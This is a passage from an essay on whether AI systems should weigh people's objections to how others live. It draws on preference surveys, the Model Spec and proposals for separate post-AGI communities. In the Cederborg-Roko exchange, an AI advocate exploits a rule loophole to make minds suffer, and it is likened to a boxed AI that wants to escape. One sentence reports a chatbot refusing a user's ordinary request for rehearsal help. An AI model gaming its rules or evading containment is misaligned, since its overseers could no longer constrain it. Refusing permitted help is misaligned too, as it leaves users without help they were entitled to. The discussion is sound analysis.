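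One question in the public data was whether people should stop eating beef. Answer A set out the considerations and left the decision to the reader, B defended eating beef as a personal right, C urged people to keep eating it for the sake of their heritage, and D said everyone should stop. Of the 14 people who assessed these answers, eight gave the same ranking both times, four changed only which answers they tied, and two reversed the order of at least one pair.

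Nine of the 14 flagged D as unacceptable, and several complained that it took the choice away from people. One participant thought the question had a single correct answer and put B first both times, so they seem to have believed it was a moral truth that everybody should choose for themselves.

Fourteen people and one question are far too few to estimate a rate, and a full count wouldn't show how many people condemn others. Daniel would probably rank the answers the same way both times. So might Ruth, if she likes even-handed answers and thinks they are best for everyone. A more informative case is a person who ranks D first for herself and A first for the world, perhaps a vegetarian who would welcome some encouragement but doesn't want chatbots to preach at the public.

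The ranking by one's own preferences also isn't quite what Dworkin meant by a personal preference. In 41 per cent of assessments, participants said they were not at all likely to ask a chatbot such a question. In those cases, they were mostly ranking what a chatbot should tell somebody else. One question came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The researchers condensed the participants' criteria into four, one of which was that the answer should affirm same-sex relationships as no less legitimate than heterosexual ones. Many readers will agree with that criterion, but it expresses a preference about what another family is told.

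Of all the data, the flags come closest to recording a wish that nobody should get an answer. Participants used them in 4,901 assessments, about 27 per cent of the total. But participants had instructions to flag both safety violations and very poor quality, so a flag may mean only that the answer was bad. One person flagged all four beef answers because "we all deserve good things".

### When objections become vetoes

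These ambiguities matter more if someone treats an objection as a vote to forbid. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study rules for deciding which options a society should consent to. Each person reports how much she likes every option and which ones she accepts. One rule lets a group block an option that all its members reject, provided that

share of options they all like better > 1 − (group's share of the population)

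The purpose is to protect minorities, since a small group that shares a strong objection can block what it finds worst, whatever everyone else says.

Suppose the town has ten possible policies on uploading, and fifteen of its 100 residents reject compulsory uploading and rank it last. They all prefer the other nine-tenths of the policies, which is more than 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, so they can block it. Ruth would want that protection. But if fifteen residents reject letting other people upload and rank that policy last, they can block it too, and the other 85 can't overrule them. The ten residents who want to upload can't block a ban, even if they all rank it last, because nine-tenths is not more than 1 − 0.10 = 0.9.

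Dong and colleagues require that anyone can identify which group blocked an option, which makes the group accountable for its veto. Someone would still have to ask whether the group was defending how its own members live or objecting to how other people live.

### "Never" and "not unless I ask"

People sometimes show which of the two they mean when they can answer in their own words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave, taken from a survey called PRISM. Some attached conditions, such as one who wanted no aggressive or abusive language "unless expressly requested" and another who wrote that the AI should never sound human unless asked to. Others allowed no exceptions, including one who wanted it never to recommend anything "underhanded, unfair or illegal".

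A person who writes "unless requested" leaves room for others to ask, while one who writes "never" may want the rule to apply to everyone. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that comparisons of two answers lose this distinction, but they don't report how many people drew it.

The survey question may also have blurred the distinction. It asked people to imagine instructing an AI and to write principles it would always try to follow, without making clear whether the AI was their own assistant or everybody's. Someone who wanted replies that matched his religious views was presumably describing his own assistant, but for many other respondents it is hard to tell which they meant.

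About 11 per cent of the 1,500 brought up the limits that developers place on what an AI will say or do. Of these people, 65 per cent wanted such limits, 23 per cent rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings. One user was frustrated that a chatbot wouldn't help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. The refusal may well have spared somebody offence, but it denied this user help with a private conversation.

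### What users can change and what they can't

OpenAI deals with some of this by ranking its rules. According to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the hard safety boundaries take priority over the request. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's blog commentary on an earlier version, gives the order as platform rules, which bind everybody, then developers, users and guidelines. Guidelines are defaults that a user can override.

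The earlier version prohibited sexual content involving minors outright and restricted dangerous information and sensitive personal data. It allowed erotica and gore, which many people find disgusting, in appropriate contexts. This is fairly close to Mill's view, since it kept outright bans for content that harms others and dealt with disgust by limiting where and when content could appear. But the platform rules also required the model to comply with applicable laws. If Daniel persuaded his parliament to ban uploading, his condemnation would affect the assistant's behavior through the law.

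OpenAI's 2025 post says the company is less likely to adopt a change suggested by participants' answers the higher it would rank in the order of rules, especially at platform level, where rules are hardest to override. People who find something repellent can therefore shift a default more easily than they can get it forbidden for everyone. This gives minorities some protection, but only because OpenAI keeps the binding decisions for itself.

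A further, practical reason for caution was that the participants considered each question on its own and didn't necessarily weigh wider effects, such as the use of chatbots for mass political persuasion. Their disagreements with the Spec clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. On these topics it is especially hard to tell whether people don't want to read something themselves or think nobody should.

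Other proposals distinguish less sharply between personal aversion and condemnation of others. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe "personalisation within bounds", which lets people adapt a model to their liking as long as they don't break certain community values or rules. If the community's values include a horror of uploading, the bounds would enforce it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also report that the 2023 constitution for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, included a principle that the model should choose the reply a non-Western audience would be least likely to view as harmful or offensive. The principle was meant to take more people's feelings into account, but it covers people who would only hear that somebody else had received the reply, as well as those who would receive it.

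Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would derive the limits from the role an AI plays. They say a good assistant respects the values of the person it serves, may try to dissuade someone who wishes harm out of anger, and might refuse to harm others directly. They think everyone with a stake in these standards should negotiate them, instead of an AI adding up preferences. Daniel would want to take part in that negotiation. Whether he should depends on the original question of whether a strong opinion about other people's lives gives him a stake.

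### Questions that could sort an objection

To find out why someone objects to uploading, a researcher could change the imagined circumstances and ask whether the person still wants others stopped. The table shows how four people might answer. Ruth isn't in it because she doesn't want to stop anyone, though she would still refuse uploading for herself in all of these circumstances.

| Person | She or he would never learn of any upload | Uploaded people and their machines would stay far away | Nobody could ever be pressed to upload |
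|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour who dislikes living beside the machines | Mostly drops the wish | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Worker who fears that employers will favour uploads | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it |
| Outsider who only wants to sleep | Drops it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Daniel | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The wording of the first condition matters. If the researcher asks, "Would it bother you if you never knew?", nearly everybody will say no, since nobody is bothered by what they don't know. It is better to ask, "Suppose you will forget tonight that uploading exists. Do you still want it stopped?" The outsider would say no if he only wanted to be able to sleep, but Daniel would say yes because he thinks people would go on dying.

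This shows that Daniel's wish is about other people, but not whether it is kind, cruel or well founded, so his claim that uploading kills would still need checking.

Neither the surveys on uploading nor the Cologne experiment measured how much people care. A researcher could do so by asking residents to give up part of their own fee to prevent an upload in a distant town. Ruth would keep her money, but someone who paid would show a real wish to stop others, and the amount would roughly indicate how strong that wish was.

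Refusing to pay to prevent an act would be weaker evidence than agreeing to pay. A poor person may care a lot but have no money to spare. Another person may think nobody should have to pay to prevent a wrong, just as someone might condemn burglary and still refuse to pay burglars not to break in. People give unreliable answers about situations they have never imagined, so researchers should first try all these questions on something familiar, such as meat or tattoos, where they can compare what people say with what they do.

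An AI might be able to sort the written reasons instead of asking the questions, and CoVal offers a little support for this. Hitzig and colleagues scored new answers against the participants' criteria, and people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The reasons evidently carry some information, but they leave out much of what moved people.

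Sorting written answers by the values they express is hard. Two human coders did this for a tenth of the PRISM answers, and their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model agreed with a human coder about as well, at 0.55. The answers averaged 40 words, and coders would probably find it no easier to tell aversion from condemnation in texts that short, particularly when the writers had not thought about the difference.

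### Once people know what counts

The people in these studies had little reason to disguise their motives, because no law depended on their answers. That changes if an AI acts on the answers and everyone knows that it leaves out condemnation. Daniel's best move is then to say that he can't bear to live near uploaded people. If 41 of the sixty people who want uploading stopped relabel their 2 units each as a preference about their own surroundings, they have 82 units against the ten uploaders' 80, and the ban wins. If they also exaggerate, nine people who claim 9 units each are enough.

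Some of them wouldn't be lying, because people who feel strongly that something is wrong often look for a way it affects them, and usually find one. In the imagined Texas admissions committee, too, contempt for black applicants appeared in the accounts as a worry about donations.

A scheme that Edward Clarke proposed in 1971 discourages exaggeration by making anyone whose report changes the outcome pay what the change costs everybody else. This gives people a reason to be honest about how much they care, but not about why they care. If all sixty relabel their 2 units, the ban wins by 120 to 80. Without any one of them it would still win by 118 to 80, so nobody has changed the outcome and nobody pays.

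A better defence is to offer each person the remedy that fits the stated complaint. The town could move the machines to the far side of a hill for those who say they mind living beside them, and forbid employers to favour uploads for those who say they fear pressure. Suppose moving the machines leaves each uploader 1 unit worse off, so that the ten have 70 in all. The honest neighbour gets what she asked for, while someone who only pretended to mind living beside the machines gains nothing, because he never wanted them moved. If he rejects the move and keeps raising new complaints, his motive becomes fairly clear.

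The remedy also reduces the need to judge people's sincerity. The town can move the machines without deciding whether a particular resident hates noise or hates uploads, as long as the move burdens the ten only slightly.

People would adapt to this too, by choosing complaints that only a ban could resolve. A resident might say that she can't raise her children as she wishes in a country where anyone uploads at all. The town could ask for more evidence before accepting such a claim, but it would sometimes be wrong. If employers found ways round any rule against favouring uploads, the worker who said that only a ban would protect her would have been telling the truth.

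Like objectors, AI developers can have a motive to mislabel objections. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers answer to investors and markets even when they aim to serve everybody. A company that sold uploading would profit if its AI classified every objection, including the worker's, as condemnation of others.

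## Opt-in communities and the conflicts they leave

A company that misclassifies objections does the most damage when one policy binds everyone. So far the town of 100 has needed one rule on uploading for all its residents. If the town could split up, the sixty could live under a ban and the ten without one, and nobody would need to work out which of the sixty meant what they said.

Opt-in pluralism is a system in which people choose which way of life or community to join, and nobody imposes one on outsiders. Today a group that wants its own laws needs land, money and the state's permission. Very advanced AI might make room and wealth plentiful, so the idea often appears in proposals for what such an AI should do.

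### Islands and private worlds

The best-known philosophical version of this idea is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). At the end of the book, he asked readers to imagine that anyone could create a world and fill it with people, who could leave and create worlds of their own. Only worlds that nobody wanted to leave would last. You couldn't keep a world in which everybody served you, because the servants would leave. Nozick thought real societies could come closer to this by having many communities that people may found, join and leave.

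Nozick also sorted utopians by how they treat people who disagree. An imperialist would force everyone into one kind of community, a missionary would only try to persuade them, and an "existential" utopian just wants his preferred kind of community to exist. Only the imperialist can't accept Nozick's framework. Daniel is an imperialist in this sense, even if his motives are kind.

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas describes a free society as a collection of separate associations that tolerate one another. The associations needn't be liberal internally, but members must be free to leave. In a 2014 blog post, Scott Alexander imagines an Archipelago where every group has its own island, and a central government stops the islands from attacking each other and protects the right to leave.

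With AI, each person could have a private world, probably a simulated one, as isolated from the others as its owner wanted. Friends could share one. Defenders of this idea treat it as a minimum. People might negotiate something better, but nobody should end up with less. Roko (2024) suggests something similar in a blog post, *The ELYSIUM Proposal*. Each person would have an AI advocate that works out what they would want on reflection and builds it, and people could pool their resources. A few rules would bind everyone. Nobody could inflict unwanted torture or use a private world as a weapon, and anyone who created a new mind would need its enthusiastic consent to being created.

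With separation, the town's ten gain their 80 units and the thirty are as safe as before. If 45 of the sixty object only to living beside the machines, distance removes their objection, but the other fifteen, who want uploading stopped wherever it happens, still lose 2 units each, or 30 in all.

Opt-in pluralism therefore fully satisfies self-regarding aversion, so long as the averse person's way of life doesn't depend on others who would rather live elsewhere. Ruth can live in a village of a thousand flesh-and-blood neighbours only if enough people want to live there with her. Opt-in pluralism satisfies condemnation only within the community of those who condemn. The fifteen can ban uploading in their own community and refuse to admit uploaded people, but they can't stop the ten from uploading elsewhere.

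### Wishes about everywhere

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2024) calls wishes like those of the fifteen "meddling preferences", meaning preferences about what other people do within a space that is properly their own. He imagines a law-abiding sect whose members spend all their spare money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their backyards. A liberal would leave them alone as long as they broke no laws and didn't directly hurt anyone.

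Roko thinks people care much less about wishes for the whole universe than about having a place of their own. He says most conflict comes from proximity, and people rarely pursue a vendetta against someone on another continent. This is somewhat reassuring, but pursuing a stranger that far away is hard. Californians voted to stop strangers from eating horse when doing so required no sacrifice from them, and an AI could make many more wishes that easy to act on. However, answering a survey or voting is also easy, so people may overstate how much they care about distant conduct. Roko expects people to haggle over their rights in each other's utopias, and he admits that he has no fully satisfactory answer.

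In another essay, Carlsmith doubts that people's values would converge if they thought them through. Moral views that agree on everyday cases, such as not stealing from the poor, can recommend very different futures when people apply them consistently and with unlimited power. If he is right, abundance gives people more reason to live in separate communities, and more to be appalled by in the others.

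### Status and the people it needs

Some things people want, such as admiration and high office, are only worth having if others have less of them, and in a community of 100 only one person can come first.

Having many communities eases competition for status. Nozick observed that people would feel less inferior in a society that didn't agree on what counts as doing well. A champion gardener who lives among gardeners needn't mind being bad at chess. But this won't satisfy someone who wants to outrank his old classmates after they have all moved to other communities.

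Roko expects that most people, given the resources, would want a utopia full of other humans with themselves at the top. Few existing people would volunteer for the lower ranks, so the owner of such a utopia would have to create new minds to fill them. His example is a man who builds a volcano lair and fills it with women created to be his concubines. They consent, but each has a narrower life than she might have had. Roko argues that banning their creation would also do harm, by depriving them of a very good existence. That argument is weak because women who never exist don't miss anything, so a ban would harm only the man.

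He would rely on informed consent, perhaps with a test of how much of a mind's existence is miserable. The women's protection would depend mainly on the test, because the lair's owner would also have designed their consent. But the test would miss a cheerful woman whose maker had left her unable to want anything else.

The man could have characters with no experiences, which would wrong nobody. If he complained that this wasn't the same, his reason would matter. He might want real company, which he could look for among people free to refuse him. Or he might want someone who really minds being beneath him, which is close to the malice that Harsanyi excluded when adding up people's preferences.

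### Children and new minds

Children live in communities they didn't choose. Nozick noted that children need to know what else is on offer, but their parents may think it vital that they don't find out. In a passage of Alexander's post that Roko quotes, the central government enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and every child takes a class from a government representative who describes the other communities and explains how to ask to leave.

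A community of people like Daniel would therefore have to let a stranger tell its children that people elsewhere upload themselves. Many parents would see this as the kind of interference they had moved to escape.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, tailcalled, argued that respect for personal boundaries can't settle what parents may do. Sexual abuse overrides a child's boundaries, but so does making the child go to school or get vaccinated. People mostly tell these apart by whether they harm the child, and they disagree bitterly about what counts as harm. So the central government has to decide what counts as harm before it can decide when to leave families alone.

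Uploading would create its own hard cases. Parents who upload might want to take their six-year-old with them. She can't opt in, but leaving her behind would also hurt her. If her parents can still talk to her and look after her through a machine, it seems better to make her wait until she is grown, because the procedure destroys the brain and can't be undone.

New minds need protection too. Carlsmith writes that once people can create suffering minds on personal computers, owning a backyard won't entitle anyone to abuse digital minds in it, just as it doesn't entitle them to abuse their children. Nor could Victor torment minds he made on a private island. Somebody would have to check for abuse, and Steven Byrnes, another commenter on the essay, points out that this becomes awkward when people can create sentient minds in private on their own hardware. An automatic inspector could help protect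 the owner's privacy by reporting only whether it had found torture.

Created minds would also need resources of their own to be able to leave their makers. Giving every new mind an equal share would reward whoever made the most of them, as giving each an equal vote would. One remedy is to require the maker to set aside enough of his own share for each mind to live elsewhere. If his share is S and each mind needs e to live on, he can create at most S ÷ e minds.

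### When leaving is hard

A young man grows up in the community that the sixty founded. He would gain 8 units by uploading, but his family would never speak to him again, which he would feel as a loss of 10. He stays. In general, a member leaves only if

value of the best alternative − value of staying > cost of leaving

A community that is hard to leave can therefore treat its members worse than its rivals would and still keep them, as long as leaving would be worse for them than staying. An AI would misread the young man if it took his staying as proof that he shared his neighbours' values.

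Kukathas thinks members are free to leave a community as long as nobody holds them there by force, even if they would lose almost everything by leaving. He would say that the young man has made a choice. That is a defensible account of freedom, but it is a poor guide to what people want, which an AI that aggregates values needs to know.

Abundance reduces some of these hardships. An AI could guarantee a home and an income to anyone who left, so nobody would have to stay because they were poor. But it couldn't make the young man's parents speak to him without forcing them to associate with someone they reject.

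Leaving isn't always possible. A person who uploads by a destructive method can't return to life in a biological body, although he might be able to rent an artificial one. An AI that runs someone's private world could also make it so absorbing that she never thinks of leaving. And some people want a commitment they can't escape, but a monastery couldn't offer irrevocable vows if the central government always let members out. Nozick thought a free system would even let a person sell himself into slavery, whereas Mill would have refused to enforce the sale.

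### What the islands share

In the same thread, tailcalled uses sunlight to show that boundaries don't fully separate people. Neighbouring buildings inevitably affect each other, and if every owner can veto a loss of light, nobody can build the homes that people need. Islands and planets are further apart than houses, but they still share some things, including whatever nobody has claimed yet.

Carlsmith takes up this problem by imagining that the paperclip sect succeeds. Its members are cleverer and harder-working than other people, and they come to own most of the future without breaking any law. Everyone else keeps a backyard that is huge by today's standards, but nearly all the reachable galaxies become paperclips. He would consider this a catastrophic waste. But he thinks it resembles a race between two countries to settle empty land, and is very different from an invasion. The loser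 of such a race has a reason to compete harder, but not the same right to use violence as a victim of invasion.

In a later talk, Carlsmith argued that good values may be unable to compete with "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. A community that spends its wealth on music grows more slowly than one that spends it on expansion. Whether this matters to the musicians depends on whether they can defend what they have. One commenter on the talk roughly guessed an 80 per cent chance that space favours defenders. Byrnes fears that attackers might have the advantage, because self-replicating machines could be easier to build than to stop. If so, a single reckless community could destroy all the others, and the central government would have to control some technologies everywhere.

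Dividing up the future may be irreversible. Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, raised this in reply to Carlsmith's suggestion that AIs with unusual values should have some influence over a shared society. In Dai's scenario, our descendants study ethics for millions of years, find out which view was right, and discover that others already control most of the universe. He would rather hold resources back until that question is settled. The same argument applies to handing out islands. Carlsmith replied that Dai's argument would also justify a small team of AI developers keeping all the power until they had worked out whether to share it. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out leaving some of the universe unassigned.

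### An advocate that wants to hurt someone

Thomas Cederborg, who found the flaw in bargaining from a random-dictator baseline, raised a different objection in reply to Roko's post. He assumed that the proposal's rules all worked perfectly and that each person's advocate represented them perfectly.

In the example, Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone and would prefer a world without heretics. But he cares a great deal that the AI that builds his utopia is ethical, and he believes an ethical AI must punish any heretics who exist. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's advocate tries to hurt him without breaking the rules.

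1. The advocate designs a mind called OldSteve, who is what Steve would become in some particular set of circumstances. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself.
2. OldSteve believes that he has a moral duty to exist, so he enthusiastically consents to being created.
3. He suffers horribly because of how his own mind works. Nobody tortures him.
4. The advocate makes many slightly different copies and keeps them alive for a long time.

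A new rule could forbid this trick, but Cederborg thinks a cleverer AI would find another that no human had thought of. He compares the advocate to an AI that people want to keep in a box. If it matters that the AI stays inside, they shouldn't build one that is clever and wants to get out. Roko's proposal would create billions of advocates, many of which would want to hurt somebody.

Roko answered that this is a problem only if the advocates are far more capable than the AIs that check for aggression. Cederborg replied that he had already assumed perfect checking, and that the checkers would be perfectly enforcing rules that contain a loophole. Cederborg is right if the checkers enforce a fixed list of rules, but a checker as intelligent as the advocate, with the task of protecting Steve, could recognize OldSteve's purpose.

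Such a checker would also need limits, or it would have to protect Daniel from the distress of knowing that other people upload. It could ask whether somebody would have acted the same way if the person complaining had never existed. Bob's advocate would not have made OldSteve without Steve, whereas the ten would have uploaded with or without Daniel. To apply this test, the checker would have to read other AIs' motives reliably, which may not be possible.

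Roko also suggested a "cosmic block", with which people could stop other utopias from knowing anything about them beyond a few specified tests. Bob's advocate couldn't target Steve if it didn't know he existed. Cederborg objected that Bob already knows Steve, so the block would mean erasing Bob's memories of Steve, including every conversation in which somebody mentioned him. This would damage the evidence the advocate uses to work out what Bob wants. The advocate would still aim to punish heretics, and it could look for traces Steve had left on his family and colleagues. Roko partly conceded, saying that the advocate might make and mistreat an "OldEve" modelled on someone similar to Steve.

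For condemners who aren't cruel, the block would work much like hiding uploads from the 10,000 outsiders. Daniel would stop objecting only because he had forgotten that anyone uploads.

### Paying to stop something

Roko also suggested that if one person spends an amount of resources R on a computation, anybody else could prevent it by giving up the same amount. Both amounts would be destroyed. He hoped this would give people who hate something in another utopia an option that takes fewer resources than attacking the whole system. Because both sides lose resources, they would also have a strong reason to negotiate.

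Cederborg replied that people who need few resources could use the rest to harm others. If everyone starts with 1 share, it takes 1 share to stop everything in one person's utopia, which would kill him. Ten people who dislike nine others could kill them all with 9 of their 10 shares, and they may be content to live on a tenth of a share each. A majority of 55 in 100 could use 45 shares to wipe out the other 45 people's resources. This would destroy 90 per cent of all resources but leave the majority 10 shares, some of which they could use to hurt the minority.

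Roko replied that a majority so hostile would prevent anyone from building the system. Cederborg thinks this confuses people today with their future advocates. A majority might hurt a minority if it could do so without giving up anything it values, yet not care enough to start a dangerous fight now.

The amount an objector must give up to stop an activity is also badly designed for people like the ten, because it depends on how many resources the activity uses and not on how much it matters to the person doing it. The easiest ways of life to stop are therefore those that use few resources, even if they are precious to the people living them. If an uploaded mind runs on a thousandth of a share, for example, a single objector can stop it by giving up a thousandth of his own.

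### Trading with condemners

Objectors could instead offer people something they want. The *Moral trade* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes the general idea as coordinated action that each party considers better than the alternative by their own moral view.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to protect nature, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If they fight for control, each gets 50 units on average. If they agree to reduce suffering in the ways that interfere least with what the ecologists value, each gets 60 for certain. Both can gain because their values aren't exact opposites.

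Daniel and the ten do look like exact opposites on whether uploading should happen at all, but they may not be on the details. Daniel thinks that destructive uploading kills, while the ten want to live in a computer and may not care how they get there. Suppose the remaining fifteen objectors all think as Daniel does, and a method that leaves the body alive is ten years away. If everyone waited for it, the ten would lose 1 unit each, or 10 in all, and the fifteen would avoid losing their 30 units. Both groups would be better off if the fifteen compensated the ten with anything between 10 and 30 units. The deal would not help someone who thinks that uploading defiles people, because the new method still produces an upload.

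*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, considers when such deals are likely. Two views gain a lot from trade if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, so similar views may gain less than different ones. Two people who both value worship but follow different gods can't share a temple, while someone who mostly cares about the environment could probably make a deal with either. Forethought also warns that under majority rule, people may ban things they don't especially value but a minority values highly. The sixty would have no reason to pay the ten if they could outvote them.

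The order of negotiation could prevent this. An AI could bargain on everybody's behalf in two rounds. In the first, it would score each person's own life as though everyone else's lives were already exactly as that person wished:

first-round value of my life = the highest value I could give to my life together with any possible lives for others

Daniel would then have no complaint about the ten, so they would upload. In the second round, everybody's real preferences would count, including Daniel's, but the first round's result would be the baseline. Daniel could ask for any change, as long as the ten agreed to it. People could therefore express condemnation but not use it as a veto. One flaw is that somebody who wants to watch Steve suffer could claim that the watching is part of his own life, so his wish would survive the first round.

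### Threats

If condemners will give up resources to reduce something, other people can profit by threatening to do more of it. A resident with no interest in uploading could threaten to run a million copies of himself unless Daniel pays him. In an example from Forethought, Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does, gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been around.

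The question that exposed Bob's advocate can also separate threats from honest trades. The ten would upload even if nobody were willing to pay them to stop, but the man with the million copies wouldn't. A central government could enforce payments to the ten and punish the man, much as Roko would treat threats as organised crime. Cederborg replies that some people would carry out the threat for its own sake because they like the idea of hurting anyone who refuses to conform, so banning threats wouldn't stop them from carrying it out. Others might change their own values so that they really wanted whatever their victims hated most.

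Even a few executed threats could be very costly. If a fraction e of all resources goes into carrying them out, and each unit of bad outweighs w units of good, the value of the future is

(1 − e) − w × e

which falls to zero when e = 1 ÷ (1 + w). If bad things weigh 99 times as heavily as good ones, spending 1 per cent of resources on threats cancels out everything else. Forethought adds that people with the best moral views may be the least willing to threaten anybody, and could lose most of their resources to those who will. It isn't sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

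Honest trades also need enforcement. One comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a 2026 forum discussion, suggests that rival powers might have to build a "consensus" AI together to enforce deals about the future. That AI could do much more than enforce contracts.

People may also want to pay together for things that no private world can provide. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses outcomes that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose a thousand people each value a unit spent on themselves at 1, and a unit that anyone spends on ending suffering elsewhere at 0.01. None of them would give alone, but if each gives one unit, each loses 1 and gains 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

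The same calculation would work for a thousand people who each slightly wanted uploading stopped, so people can use a joint fund to act on condemnation as well as kindness. If the fund may only offer the ten something to abstain, they can refuse, but if it may pay for police, the islands have a common ban again.

### Pluralism as a creed

Opt-in pluralism assumes that adults are entitled to risk their own lives, a moral view Daniel doesn't share. He could say that he is being offered a community of his own in exchange for keeping quiet while people die in the next one, and that this offer is generous only to those who already think other people's deaths are none of their business.

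Carlsmith accepts that liberal norms aren't neutral and that drawing their limits depends on particular human values. But he sees a large difference between peaceful people who want odd things and people who want to murder or enslave others. He argues that the more differences in values a society accepts as grounds for coercion, the more it is asking for either violence or everyone to have the same values.

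How much of a creed the order imposes depends on what the central government guarantees.

| Guarantee | Whom it protects | Who has to give way |
|---|---|---|
| No community may attack another | Everyone | Would-be conquerors |
| Adults may leave | Unhappy members | Communities built on irrevocable vows |
| Children learn about the alternatives | Children | Communities that want to shelter them |
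| Nobody may create minds to suffer | Created minds | People who want complete privacy |

Kukathas would guarantee little beyond peace and the freedom to leave. Alexander would also guarantee the lessons for children, so his version requires more of an illiberal community but protects its children better. Anyone who wants a perfectly neutral order has to keep removing guarantees, and each removal leaves someone inside a community worse off.

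The islands could instead negotiate without a common creed. Tailcalled, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay who calls liberalism "simply wrong", suggests something like this, using a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious children. Each side could keep its own customs, but only if humans could care about child abuse among humans and not among the aliens. That asks as much of people as toleration does. Another commenter, xpym, defends liberalism as the best way anyone has found to handle clashing values short of war.

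The burdens still aren't equal, because a universal ban takes away the life the ten want, while opt-in pluralism lets Daniel keep the life he wants and takes away only his say over theirs. Someone who thinks God's law matters more than his own life will reject this way of measuring the loss, and no guarantees will satisfy him.

Daniel's own complaint is easier to answer, because he says that people are dying. Carlsmith notes that when Yudkowsky wanted humans to intervene, he wrote about aliens that eat suffering children rather than aliens that make paperclips. Most liberals would intervene to save the children, and Daniel thinks uploading is more like eating children than making paperclips. The central government therefore can't leave each island to decide whether people survive uploading. If it found that customers who expected to wake up were dying, it would have to close the clinics everywhere.
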